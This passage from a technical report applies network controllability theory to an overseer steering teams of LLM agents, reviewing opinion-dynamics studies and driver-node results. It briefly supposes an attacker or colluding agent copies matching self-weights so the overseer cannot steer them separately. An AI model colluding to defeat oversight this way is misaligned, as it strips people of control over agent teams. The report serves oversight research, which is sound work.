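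The prediction test may be easier than it looks because, according to Abedini and colleagues, beliefs usually settle in fewer than ten rounds. A forecast that repeated the beliefs from the seventh round might also do well.

In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), how well the DeGroot model fit the agents' opinions depended heavily on the language model. Five agents spent 20 rounds discussing a fictional question, "What kind of person is Noah?", and a sentiment classifier scored their messages. The DeGroot model's summed error was 0.0087 for DeepSeek V3, 0.107 for Qwen2.5 and 1.1025 for Mistral Large. The researchers told the agents to combine others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to telling them to follow the DeGroot model. A very low error can also mean that the agents soon agreed,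 because any averaging rule predicts that agents who agree will keep the same opinion.

Another experiment used a group of five different models. Although the agents were in the same discussion, 7 of the 25 fitted DeGroot weights were zero. In a second run, with prompts that suited the Friedkin–Johnsen model, 10 were zero, many of them in different places. For example, DeepSeek V3 gave Qwen2.5 a weight of 0.76 in one run and zero in the other. Some of these zeros may arise only because the fitting method does not allow negative weights. An overseer could not safely infer the zero-nonzero pattern from fits like these.

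Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, ran much longer conversations, with 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents and 80 rounds. The agents usually reached agreement, and disagreement halved about as quickly as the second eigenvalue predicts. But the DeGroot model correctly predicted whether they would settle on a position that was for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, about as often as random guessing. Even groups that started mostly in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, while agents discussing veganism leaned in favour.

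A shared bias would explain both parts of this result. If every agent moves a small fraction of the way towards the same fixed opinion in each round, the group still reaches agreement, but on that opinion. With a fraction of 5%, the weight of the original average falls below 2% after 80 rounds (0.95^80 ≈ 0.017). Disagreement would shrink only slightly faster than in the DeGroot model. Yazici and colleagues' results therefore count against the DeGroot model but are compatible with a linear equation that has a constant term.

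The same equation could account for much of the disagreement between the studies. Probine and colleagues assigned stances that often differed from the language model's own leaning, so they needed a separate bias term. Most of the agents in Abedini and colleagues' experiments started from their own answers, so a pull towards the starting opinion would have the same effect as a bias term. The study by He and colleagues used a topic on which the models should have had no leaning. This can't be the whole explanation, since Mistral Large fitted poorly on that topic.

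The studies also measured opinion in different ways. The probabilities an agent reports for a fixed list of answers are probably less noisy than the sentiment of a paragraph. When Yazici and colleagues stopped telling agents in the prompt how much weight to give their own opinions, the final spread of opinions roughly doubled, from 0.083 to 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Direct measurements of a single update

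All of these studies fit equations to whole conversations. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) instead measured how an agent's belief changes after a single message. It gave eight small models a prior position, a peer's position and a particular wording of the peer's message, in 73,080 combinations. It took each agent's degree of belief from the probabilities the model assigned to possible numerical answers, so it needed no separate scoring program.

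Dhayalkar calculated a realised weight for each exchange by dividing the agent's change of opinion by the gap between the peer's opinion and the agent's. A weight of 1 means the agent adopted the peer's view, and 0 means it ignored the peer. Some weights were negative, meaning the agent moved away from the peer's view. Agents also moved outside the range of opinions they had seen, which is impossible in the DeGroot model.

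However, a linear model with a constant term allows both moves outside the range of the two opinions and negative realised weights. Suppose an agent's next opinion is 0.6 times its own, plus 0.1 times the peer's, plus 0.3 times a shared bias of 0.9. If the agent is at 0.5 and the peer is at 0.4, the agent moves to 0.61, outside the range from 0.4 to 0.5. The realised weight is −1.1, even though the peer's opinion has a positive weight in the equation. A negative realised weight may therefore come from bias rather than hostility to the peer.

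His finding about wording is more damaging to the linear premise, because the realised weight changed with how the peer's message was framed. Two teams with the same graph and the same starting opinions could therefore follow different paths. The entries of A would then depend on what the agents write as well as on who writes to whom. An overseer might reduce this dependence by requiring a standard message format, but nobody seems to have tested that.

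Dhayalkar also used the measured updates to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. The graph's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in where the populations ended up, and for four of the eight models the population became confident in false claims. This fits Yazici and colleagues' finding that the graph affects how fast agents agree but has little effect on what they agree on. Both results concern groups with no outside intervention, so they don't show what an overseer could achieve by writing to some of the agents. The graph would still determine which agents the overseer's messages could reach.

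The tested models are mostly old. Dhayalkar tested models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 in a paper that appeared in October 2026. Abedini and colleagues used the newest ones, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and nobody seems to have published a comparable fit for the strongest models of late 2026. It is hard to guess how good such a fit would be, because Abedini and colleagues' worst fit was for their smallest model, Ministral 3 14B, but He and colleagues' worst was for Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters. Probine and colleagues suggest that newer models may give more weight to the current conversation, though they say that three models are too few to be sure.

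A linear equation with constants seems a reasonable approximation for agents discussing one question in a fixed format. The evidence is much weaker for the size of individual weights, and weaker still for whether they stay the same when the topic or wording changes.

### When linear control theory misleads

*Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks* (Jiang and Lai, 2019) is the most direct criticism of applying linear control theory to nonlinear networks. Jiang and Lai compared two ways of ranking the nodes in 43 plant-pollinator networks and a network of yeast genes. These networks can collapse suddenly when conditions worsen, and they may not recover when conditions improve.

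For the nonlinear ranking, Jiang and Lai simulated a collapsed network and held one pollinator species at a fixed abundance. They gradually strengthened the benefits that the species give one another until the whole network recovered. A species ranked higher if the network recovered sooner. For the linear ranking, they treated the same network as linear, randomly generated 1,000 of the smallest possible sets of driver nodes, and counted how often each node appeared in them.

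In most of the networks, well-connected species contributed most to recovery, while the smallest driver sets tended to include poorly connected ones. In part of the yeast network, a few genes that appeared in more than 80% of the driver sets could not restore the network at all.

But the two rankings measure different things. A node appears in many driver sets because the rest of the network can't steer it independently, and such a node isn't necessarily good at moving others. For example, when Jiang and Lai checked the linear ranking on a roundworm's nervous system, it rated muscle cells almost twice as important as motor neurons, even though the signals run from neurons to muscles. They also acknowledge that recovery from collapse is a special kind of control.

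Liu and colleagues' method places inputs mostly away from hubs, which makes sense if an overseer wants to set each agent's state independently. But Jiang and Lai's simulations suggest that a well-connected agent may be a better place to start when trying to correct a mistake the whole team shares.

Linear theory remains useful for small corrections near an equilibrium, where an overseer can reach every nearby state if the linear approximation is controllable. Sun, Cornelius and colleagues (2011), in *Comment on "Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics"*, showed why this reasoning fails away from equilibrium. An agent that the overseer doesn't write to is already drifting, and to push it back the overseer may have to move the other agents so far that the approximation is no longer valid.

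Their simplest counterexample has two nodes. The overseer writes only to the first, and the second changes at the rate

x₂² + a(x₁² − x₂²), with a between 0 and 1

This equals a·x₁² + (1 − a)·x₂², which is never negative, so the second node can never decrease, whatever the overseer does to the first. Yet the linear approximation at almost any state has an arrow from the first node to the second, so it passes Lin's test. A coder whose commitment to a plan could only grow would be uncontrollable in the same way.

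The earlier steering example that set the planner to 15 runs into this limit. Dividing all its inputs by 15 keeps the planner within the scale, but the coder and the reviewer then reach only about 0.07 and −0.07. If a team has settled on a false belief, the local result covers small movements around that belief, so it doesn't guarantee that the overseer can bring the team to the truth.

Some nonlinear networks allow much larger movements. In *On the Observability and Controllability of Leaky-ReLU Networks*, Sun, Ching and colleagues (2026) studied agents that form a weighted sum, leave it unchanged if it is positive, and multiply it by a fraction, such as 0.1, if it is negative. Such an agent might, for example, respond fully to encouragement but only weakly to criticism. The overseer sets the state of each driver node directly, and the network determines the states of all the other agents.

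Suppose there are n agents, each of which sends to at most K others. Let N be the number of groups that receive nothing from outside, where a group is a set of agents that can all reach one another (or a single agent). The overseer then never needs more driver nodes than

N + (K − 1)(n − N)/K, rounded down

Some networks need exactly this many, while others need only one. For a planner that writes to a coder and a reviewer, n is 3, K is 2 and N is 1, so the limit is two. The overseer can set the planner and the coder directly and choose the planner's previous message so that the reviewer reaches its target state. For a planner with ten workers, the limit is ten. Both limits match the linear results for agents without self-weights.

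The bend doesn't matter because the overseer can work backwards from any desired output to an input that produces it. The proof extends to any function that can output every number. It doesn't extend to functions that level off, such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose values stay between −1 and 1. Opinion scores are usually limited in this way, and an agent that is nearly certain may hardly respond to another message. The proof also assumes that weights and response functions stay fixed, and Dhayalkar's results on wording cast doubt on that.

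### What a single score leaves out

Even a perfect model of opinion scores would describe only part of an agent's behavior. Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, put 50 Llama 3.2 agents in a fully connected group in which up to ten held a fixed extreme view. The neutral agents adopted the wording of the extreme ones even when their numerical opinions moved only moderately, so an overseer who watched only the scores would have missed much of the change. The agents' opinions also shifted further than a Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted, but Berjawi and colleagues chose that model's parameters in advance, and a fitted version might have done better.

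Memory is a related difficulty because the linear equation assumes that the past affects the next step only through the current scores. Probine and colleagues' agents also kept a history of their private justifications, so two agents could hold the same score for different reasons and respond differently to the same message. An agent that writes software has far more of this hidden state, including its plan, its files and the results of earlier commands.

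Tools add influences that come from neither the overseer nor the other agents. If a test fails, a coder may abandon a plan that everyone on the team supports. Actions can also have effects that a change of opinion doesn't undo. If a coder has already released a faulty change to users, an overseer might bring the coder's commitment to it back to zero, but the users would still have the faulty software.

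One of Abedini and colleagues' two tasks came closer to such work than any other task in these experiments. Agents chose the most suitable software tool for a request, but they saw only the tools' names and never ran the tools. The good fit on that task is therefore evidence about how agents discuss a choice of tool, and it may not carry over to agents that run the tool and see the result.

One remedy would be to describe each agent with several numbers, such as its confidence in the plan, its progress and the number of failing tests. We can apply Lin's theorem to this description by treating each number as a separate node. But the overseer would then need to know which numbers affect which others inside each agent, and a record of messages between agents doesn't show this.

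## Why one input is usually enough once agents keep their own state

Message logs don't include self-weights, which represent what each agent does on its own, yet these can change the number of inputs an overseer needs more than any message does. In *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012) accepted Liu, Slotine and Barabási's mathematics but objected to the 2011 driver-node counts because the network data included no self-weights. Proteins break down and neurons return to a resting level without a signal from any other node. Cowan and colleagues argued that with a self-weight at every node, one input is enough for essentially any real network, whereas the original count for the yeast genes was almost 4,300.

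### Why no dilation survives

Suppose that each of N agents has its own free self-weight. The matching rule then gives the result in a few lines.

1. The N arrows that lead from an agent to itself (self-arrows) form a matching, because no two of them share a start or an end.
2. This matching covers every agent, so the rule calls for the minimum of one input.
3. No set of agents can be a dilation, because a set of k agents has at least k sources, namely the agents themselves.
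4. Of Lin's two conditions, only the path condition remains.

For such a team, structural controllability is the same thing as reachability.

Cowan and colleagues also give a proof without graphs, which makes it clearer where the control comes from. They send the same input to every agent and set all the links between agents to zero. If all the self-weights differ, the overseer can steer each agent separately by varying the shared input over time, as with the loops in Lin's cactus. Because one choice of weights works, almost all choices do, including when the links are restored.

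A single input can move two agents to different states even if they never exchange messages, provided their self-weights differ. Suppose a coder and a reviewer both start at 0, with self-weights of 0.8 and 0.4, and the overseer sends both the same signal, 5 and then −3. After the first step, both are at 5. After the second, the coder is at 4 − 3 = 1 and the reviewer is at 2 − 3 = −1.

### How many signals, and how many recipients

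The one input is one independent signal, but more than one agent may have to receive it, as the documenter's case showed. These two counts are easy to confuse because papers name them differently. Liu and Barabási count the signals as "driver nodes" and call the agents that receive them "actuator nodes". *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) distinguishes "driver" from "driven" nodes, and points out that with self-weights everywhere, the 2011 theorem gives a single driver connected to every node in the network. In this report's terms, that is one signal and N driver nodes.

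Cowan and colleagues showed that the signal usually needs far fewer recipients. It only has to go to what they call a power dominating set, the smallest set of agents such that every other agent is downstream of at least one of them. (Graph theorists usually define this term more strictly.) We can find such a set by picking one agent from each group that receives nothing from outside the group. As before, a group is a set of agents that can all reach one another, or a single agent.

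Cowan and colleagues prove this by keeping one path from the signal to each agent, setting all other links to zero, and giving every agent a different self-weight. By the PBH test, the system is controllable if vB is nonzero for every left eigenvector v of the weight matrix. Each self-weight has one left eigenvector, whose coefficients are nonzero for that agent and for every agent on the path leading to it. That path starts at an agent that receives the signal, so vB is never zero and the system is controllable. Cowan and colleagues acknowledge that Sundaram and Hadjicostis had already obtained much the same result for discrete-time systems.

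The number of agents an overseer must write to can differ greatly from the number of different signals it needs. Suppose 30 workers report to a coordinator that sends nothing back. No other agent writes to the workers, so the overseer must write to all 30. If no agent has a self-weight, the workers need 30 different signals. With free self-weights, one signal copied to all 30 is enough. *Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics* (2011) also uses the self-arrows as a matching and concludes that a single input at an arbitrary node suffices, but this can be true only if that node can reach all the others, which no single agent in this team can do.

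When only some agents have self-weights, both counts matter. Liu and Barabási give a formula for the fewest recipients if each one gets its own signal:

recipients = D + β − α

D is the number of signals from the matching rule, and β is the number of groups that receive nothing from outside. α is the largest number of those groups that can each contain an agent needing a signal under a single maximum matching. In the earlier team, where the documenter had a self-weight and heard from nobody, D is 1, β is 2 and α is 1, which gives two recipients. An overseer can compute the number of recipients quickly even for a large team. The corresponding problem for exactly known weights is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

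### A hub with 30 workers

Suppose the messages instead run from one planner to 30 workers who don't reply. Without self-weights, this is a larger version of the earlier ten-worker team, and the overseer needs 30 signals, one for the planner and one for each of 29 workers. A signal to the planner alone controls two directions out of 31: the planner's state and one fixed pattern in which all the workers move together.

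With 31 free self-weights, the self-arrows match every agent and the planner can reach everyone, so one signal to the planner is enough. Let the planner influence worker i with weight cᵢ, and let that worker's self-weight be sᵢ. The determinant in Kalman's test is then

c₁ × c₂ × … × c₃₀ × (the product of sⱼ − sᵢ over all pairs of workers with i < j)

The earlier formula for a coder and a reviewer, c1·c2·(s2 − s1), is the case with a single pair. Thirty workers make 435 pairs. If all their self-weights lie within 0.1 of one another, the product of the differences can't exceed 10⁻⁴³⁵, but the team still counts as controllable as long as no two self-weights are equal, because the product is then not zero.

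| | No self-weights | 31 free self-weights |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows in a maximum matching | 1 | 31 |
| Independent signals needed | 30 | 1 |
| Agents that must receive a signal | Planner and 29 workers | Planner |
| Steps needed to reach any chosen state | 2 | 31 |
| Values the overseer can hold constant independently | 30 | 1 |

In the last two rows, the overseer uses the smallest sufficient number of signals, which makes control slower. An overseer who sends one number per step needs at least 31 steps to set 31 independent values, and a worker could do a lot of damage in that time.

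### Reaching a state without being able to hold it

A controllable team can reach a chosen state but may not be able to stay there. Cowan and colleagues point out that holding several quantities at chosen constant values takes at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities. This is still true when agents have self-weights.

The coder and the reviewer from before are at 1 and −1. To stay there, the coder needs an input of 0.2 at the next step and the reviewer needs −0.6, but they share one signal, so the overseer can't hold both in place. Under any constant nonzero signal, the two settle on the same side of zero, with the coder at three times the reviewer's score. The overseer could bring them back to 1 and −1 after two steps by sending 3 and then −2.04, but after the first step they would be at 3.8 and 2.6.

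This seems to me the most practical part of the critique, because oversight mostly means keeping a team in a chosen state. An overseer who wants to hold 31 agents at 31 arbitrary values needs 31 signals, regardless of what the agents remember.

### When it makes sense to leave self-weights out

In *Intrinsic dynamics induce global symmetry in network controllability*, Zhao, Wang, Liu and Slotine (2015) call the single-input result "specious" and inconsistent with observations of real systems. Liu and Slotine were two of the three scientists behind the 2011 counts. The four don't dispute that the result follows from the theorem, but they blame the assumption that all self-weights are independent, because nodes of the same kind often behave alike. As mentioned earlier, a network with identical self-weights needs as many inputs as it would with none.

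On this view, leaving out the self-arrows is a shortcut for nodes whose own dynamics are nearly the same, not a claim that they have none. *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (2016) uses this shortcut. It notes that including the self-arrows would give an answer of one signal for every network, regardless of its connections, which "tells us little" about how structure affects control.

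Cowan and colleagues concede a different exception. An overseer who acts much faster than the nodes change on their own may treat each node as keeping its state until something moves it. A missing self-arrow has this meaning in the continuous-time equations of the 2011 paper. In discrete steps, it corresponds to a self-weight of exactly 1, or perfect memory, whereas a self-weight of zero means no memory. In both cases all nodes have the same self-weight, so the number of inputs needed is the same.

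Cowan and colleagues are still reluctant to use the exception, for two reasons. Structural controllability only distinguishes zero weights from nonzero ones, so it can't represent a self-weight that is merely small. They also show that a continuous-time network without self-weights can't be stable, because its eigenvalues add up to zero and so can't all be negative. The stability argument doesn't refute Zhao and colleagues' defence, though, because nodes whose states all decay at the same rate can form a stable network and still need as many inputs as they would without self-weights.

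*Controllability and observability in complex networks* (Leitold, Vathy-Fogarassy and Abonyi, 2017) provides some evidence on how common self-influence is. It compares 35 networks that earlier papers had analysed with 18 systems whose equations of motion were available. Self-influence was rare in the 35 networks, but in each of the 18 systems more than half of the variables influenced themselves, and in the typical system nearly all did. Adding self-arrows and return arrows to the 35 networks made more than 95% of the driver nodes unnecessary.

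Their explanation is that researchers had analysed the connections between parts of a system but left out each part's effect on itself. A diagram of three water tanks, for example, shows the two pipes between them but has no line for the way the level in each tank affects how fast that tank fills or drains. Liu and colleagues had expected something similar for genes. They wrote, in a reply printed with *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, a 2011 comment by Müller and Schuppert, that genes that regulate themselves would lower the 80% figure they had reported.

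Cowan and colleagues are probably right that self-weights are the normal case. However, the dispute depends on whether the self-weights differ, and Leitold and colleagues recorded only whether the arrows exist. The two sides disagree less about the practical conclusion than their papers' titles suggest, since Cowan and colleagues themselves call the single-input result "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks. They see this as a reason to distrust structural controllability as a tool, while Zhao and colleagues see it as a reason to drop only the independence assumption.

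### What is left for an overseer of AI agents

A message log records messages between agents, but not how each agent's state depends on its own previous state. An overseer who applies the matching rule to the log alone will therefore get the number of inputs needed for agents without self-weights, perhaps without noticing that assumption.

The assumption that agents carry nothing over from one step to the next is wrong for many of them. They keep earlier messages in their context, and often notes and files as well, and the self-weights that researchers have fitted to conversations are well above zero. But a worker that a coding product starts afresh for each sub-task and then discards may carry nothing over. Two deployments with identical message graphs could therefore need 30 signals or one, depending on whether the workers persist between tasks. The overseer can usually learn from the configuration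 whether they persist. It is much harder to know whether they forget at different rates, and assuming that they do is risky when all 30 are copies of one model with the same instructions.

One signal is still enough when each agent is described by several numbers, such as its confidence and its progress. Cowan and colleagues' result covers nodes with any finite number of internal variables, provided that the internal weights are generic too. With three numbers per agent, though, the star would need 93 steps.

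The guarantee is easy to check, since anyone can trace the arrows forward from the agents the overseer writes to and see who is left out. But I think passing this check provides very little assurance. A chain, a star and a fully connected team all pass with input to a single agent, so the check can't help anyone choose between them. It also misses weaknesses that the matching rule would flag. In the earlier team of planner, coder, tester and reviewer, the overseer needed a second input if the reviewer stopped reading test reports. With free self-weights, losing that link no longer requires a second input, because the planner also writes to the reviewer.

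The test is still useful when a team fails it, and the clear remedy is to send an input to the agent that no path reaches, or to one that it receives messages from. For teams that pass, Cowan and colleagues suggest asking how close the system is to being uncontrollable, since a nearly uncontrollable team may need inputs too large for anyone to send.

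## What "almost all weights" means when agents are copies of one model

If a team is structurally controllable, the weights at which control fails occupy zero volume in the space of all possible weights. The overseer's team is a single point in that space, so the overseer can conclude that it is almost certainly controllable only by assuming something about how its weights arose. That assumption is doubtful when the agents are copies of one model.

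### From zero volume to zero probability

Suppose the planner writes to a coder and a reviewer, whose self-weights are s1 and s2. If the planner influences both, control fails only when s1 = s2. If the two self-weights vary independently over a continuous range, the probability that they are equal is zero.

But if both agents run the same model with the same instructions, s1 may equal s2 in every team the developer could build. Those teams would all lie on the line s1 = s2, and Lin's theorem gives no information about particular points on that line.

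Similar training can bring weights close together without making them equal. If self-weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two of them fall within 0.01 of each other about 2% of the time. If they instead follow a normal distribution around 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.01, this happens about half the time. Exact equality has probability zero in both cases, so the theorem applies equally to both, but an overseer would need much larger inputs when the weights are nearly equal.

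A probability argument doesn't help if someone chooses the weights to defeat the overseer. An attacker who controls the reviewer's settings only has to match the coder's self-weight. Two colluding copies already have matching self-weights, so they wouldn't need to measure anything. Some teams, such as the earlier four-agent team without self-weights, resist this attack. That team's determinant, c1³·k²·m, is zero only if an agent ignores a message altogether.

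### A planner with 30 identical workers

Suppose one planner writes to 30 workers who don't reply, and the overseer writes only to the planner. The workers share a self-weight s, but the planner may influence each of them differently:

workerᵢ(t+1) = cᵢ × planner(t) + s × workerᵢ(t)

The PBH test checks for combinations of the agents' states that the inputs can't affect. If the planner has coefficient 0 and the workers have coefficients v₁ to v₃₀ that satisfy c₁v₁ + … + c₃₀v₃₀ = 0, the planner's influence cancels out and each step only multiplies the combination by s. One equation in 30 coefficients leaves 29 independent combinations of this kind, so the overseer can steer only 2 of the 31 dimensions, the same number as when the workers have no self-weights.

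Different values of cᵢ don't help, because they only change the fixed ratios in which the workers move together.

This is a serious limit if a single worker goes wrong. Suppose every cᵢ is the same, s is 0.8, and one worker is at 1 because it has adopted a flawed plan, while the other 29 are at 0. The overseer can bring the faulty worker to 0 at the next step, but only by sending the others to −0.8. The gap between the faulty worker and the others shrinks to about 0.11 after ten steps on its own, and no message to the planner can close it faster.

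The overseer can still move the whole group. *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective* (Rahmani, Ji and colleagues, 2009) studies networks in which followers keep moving towards their neighbours' states while leaders move freely. It proves that if all the leaders hold the same constant value, the followers converge to that value, even when the network is uncontrollable. This may be all an overseer needs to get 30 workers to drop the same mistaken belief.

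Full control is much more expensive. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Individual dynamics induces symmetry in network controllability*, the preprint of the paper that called the single-input result "specious", give a formula for agents of several types, where agents of one type share a self-weight:

signals needed = N − (the smallest rank of A − s·I, over all the types' self-weights s)

A includes the self-weights, and I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula assumes a sparse network whose link weights are otherwise random. For 30 identical workers, subtracting s from the diagonal leaves only zeros in every column except the planner's. The rank is 1, so the overseer needs 31 − 1 = 30 signals. The same calculation also works for mixed teams.

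| Self-weights of the 30 workers | Dimensions the overseer can steer through the planner | Signals needed for full control |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 2 | 30 |
| 29 equal, one different | 3 | 29 |
| Two groups of 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Three groups of 10 | 4 | 10 |
| All different | 31 | 1 |

The number of signals needed equals the size of the largest group of workers running the same model. Replacing one worker with a different model therefore barely reduces the number, while an even mix of two models halves it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated random networks of 1,000 to 2,000 nodes. The networks needed fewer signals as the number of node types grew, and for a given number of types, they needed the fewest when all types were equally common.

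### When identical workers also message one another

Links between workers can remove the dilation that made the star fail Lin's test, but they may not restore control. Suppose that swapping two workers' names leaves every equation unchanged, including the overseer's input, and that both workers start from zero. Whatever messages the overseer sends, swapping the names in the resulting history gives a history that obeys the same equations, with the same start and the same messages. The equations, start and messages determine only one history, so the two workers must be in the same state throughout.

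Rahmani and colleagues used this kind of symmetry to give a condition under which a network with one leader is uncontrollable. They also showed that a single leader can't control such a network if two of its eigenvalues are equal. If two independent eigenvectors v and w share an eigenvalue, any linear combination of them is also an eigenvector. One of these combinations is orthogonal to the input vector, so the network fails the PBH test.

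The name-exchange argument also holds for nonlinear agents, as long as they respond deterministically. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two copies will diverge. But the overseer doesn't choose how they diverge, and in the linear model no message to the planner can change the difference between them.

Whalen, Brennan and colleagues (2014), in *Observability and Controllability of Nonlinear Networks*, tested the effect of symmetry in networks of three simulated neurons. When all three neurons influenced one another equally, measured controllability was zero from every node. Randomly varying the connections by about 10% restored some control, although control weakened again when the connections were very strong. They point out that a symmetric network like this can pass Lin's test, since it has no dilation and no unreachable node, and still be uncontrollable because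 of its symmetry.

Equal weights are harmless in some arrangements. Suppose the overseer writes to a planner, the planner to a coder, the coder to a reviewer and the reviewer back to the planner. If every link between agents has weight w, the three columns in Kalman's test are (1, 0, 0), (0, w, 0) and (0, 0, w²), so the team is controllable for any nonzero w. The only symmetry of a one-way ring is rotation, and any rotation changes which agent receives the overseer's input. Whalen and colleagues found that their one-way ring of neurons was controllable from any node. They add an exception for an input that enters at a node no rotation moves, such as a planner who writes equally to a ring of workers.

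*Sensing and Control in Symmetric Networks*, by Dellnitz and Klus (2018), explains how a small extra constraint can reverse the result. Suppose four identical agents form a ring and each hears both neighbours. If every agent gives its left neighbour one weight and its right neighbour another, the eigenvalues differ for almost all choices of weights, and one input is enough to control the ring. If the two weights must be equal, the ring also has mirror symmetry, and two of its eigenvalues coincide whatever the weight is, so one input is never enough.

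Checking for symmetry doesn't rule out failure, either. Suppose a planner writes equally to twelve workers, each of whom reads three others with equal weight. If all the workers start at zero, each receives the same total influence at every step, so all twelve stay equal, even if no relabeling of the workers leaves the pattern of connections unchanged. Aguilar and Gharesifard study groupings of this kind in *On almost equitable partitions and network controllability*, and identify choices of leaders that break all the symmetry but still don't give control.

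### Which constraints destroy control

We can check whether a constraint matters by substituting it into the determinant. If the result is zero for all weights the constraint allows, control always fails. Otherwise, control holds for almost all of those weights.

For a planner who writes to a coder and a reviewer, the results are as follows.

| Constraint | Determinant | Controllable for |
|---|---|---|
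| None | c1·c2·(s2 − s1) | Almost all weights |
| Equal influence from the planner (c1 = c2 = c) | c²·(s2 − s1) | Almost all weights |
| Equal self-weights (s1 = s2) | 0 | No weights |
| The coder's and reviewer's weights each sum to one | (1 − s1)(1 − s2)(s2 − s1) | Almost all weights |
| Weights sum to one, and equal influence | 0 | No weights |

The DeGroot model requires each agent's weights to sum to one, so c1 = 1 − s1 and c2 = 1 − s2, and the determinant becomes c1·c2·(c1 − c2). Unequal influence from the planner is now enough for control, although it made no difference in the star with equal self-weights. An averaging agent that gives the planner more weight has less left for its own opinion, so it forgets that opinion faster. Thirty averaging workers that each give the planner a different weight would all be controllable through it.

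Similar reasoning applies to agents that respond to the difference between their own state and their neighbours'. *Structural Controllability of Networked Relative Coupling Systems* (Zhang, Xia and Zhai, 2019) gives conditions under which such networks are controllable for almost all link weights, even though each agent's internal dynamics are fixed. Identical internal dynamics therefore don't rule out control if the links vary enough.

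Another common constraint is that influence is equally strong in both directions. Menara, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *On Structural Controllability of Symmetric (Brain) Networks*, needed this assumption because their data came from brain scans that record connections without a direction. For three nodes that all influence one another, with the input at the first, the determinant is

a23·(a12² − a13²)

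where a12 is the shared weight between nodes 1 and 2, and so on. This isn't zero everywhere, so control holds for almost all symmetric weights. For brain networks with 234 regions, Menara and colleagues found a path from every region that visited each of the others once. Setting the weights on such a path to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a controllable network, so almost all symmetric weights must also work. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Structural Target Controllability of Undirected Networks*, extended the theory to several inputs, and their condition on the rank is the same comparison of agents with sources that defines a dilation.

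AI agents may not satisfy this constraint. In one discussion that He and colleagues ran between different models, DeepSeek V3 gave Qwen2.5 a weight of 0.76, but Qwen2.5 gave DeepSeek V3 only 0.06.

Menara and colleagues argue that even if a brain's weights happened to make it uncontrollable, an arbitrarily small random deviation would make it controllable. This is reasonable for brain connections, which can vary separately, but less reassuring for copies of one model, because an update to the model changes all the copies together. An update that raises every worker's self-weight by the same amount leaves the self-weights equal.

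### Testing tied weights from a diagram

F. Liu and A. S. Morse, in *A Graphical Characterization of Structurally Controllable Linear Systems with Dependent Parameters*, give a version of Lin's test that an overseer can use when they know which weights are equal but not their values. Each link has a colour, and links of the same colour share a weight.

A coloured diagram doesn't always determine whether the agents can be controlled. Suppose the coder and the reviewer each give weight p1 to their own state and to each other's, and the planner moves both with weight p2. The two agents follow the same equation, so control fails for every p1 and p2. If the planner instead moves the reviewer with weight 2·p2, the coloured diagram stays the same, but control holds for almost all values of p1 and p2. Liu and Morse therefore limit their test to weights that recur unchanged, without factors such as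 2.

One part of their test requires a network of N agents to have N links of N different colours, including links from the inputs, with no two sharing a start or an end. The star has 31 agents, a planner and 30 identical workers it influences equally, so it would need 31 colours. It fails because subtracting the common self-weight from every agent, which doesn't affect controllability, leaves only two colours, one for the overseer's input and one for the planner's influence.

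The test covers fewer cases than the paper's title might suggest, because any colour that appears on links from several senders to several recipients must appear on every link from those senders to those recipients. A self-weight shared by only the coder and the reviewer doesn't meet this condition unless each also gives the other the same weight. The one-way ring with a single shared weight doesn't meet it either, which explains how the ring can be controllable with fewer colours than agents.

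Equal weights can even make control more certain. *Strong Structural Controllability of Systems on Colored Graphs* (Jia, Trentelman and colleagues, 2018) describes a network with three leaders and three followers, in which each leader influences two followers and each follower receives input from two leaders. If all six weights are independent, the determinant for these links is a sum of two products of three weights, which can cancel if some weights are negative. If each leader influences both its followers equally, with weights c1, c2 and c3, both products equal c1·c2·c3. The determinant is then 2·c1·c2·c3, and control holds for every nonzero choice of weights. An overseer using this design for three supervising agents would want each agent to influence both its recipients equally.

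### How similar AI agents are

Researchers have compared language models' answers more often than they have compared how the models respond to one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports an average similarity of 71% to 82% between different models' answers to open-ended questions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares the distance between two models' answers with the distance between two answers from one model. A score near 1 means that changing the model makes little difference. Two measures of meaning scored 0.91 and 0.81, while two measures of wording scored 0.34 and 0.51.

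Different models also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one set of leaderboard data, models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and architectures differed, so using the best model from each of several companies may give less variety than an overseer hopes for.

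The language of the task may also matter. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that the better a model's command of a language, the less varied its writing in that language, although the study can't show that one causes the other.

None of this shows that the weights in A are equal. A shared bias makes agents give similar answers, but it enters the linear equation as a constant and so doesn't affect controllability. Two agents could drift to the same opinion at different speeds, and an overseer could use that difference to steer them separately. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) draws a related distinction between answers that mean the same and answers that models produce in a similar way. But even agents that produce answers in a similar way need not respond equally to a message.

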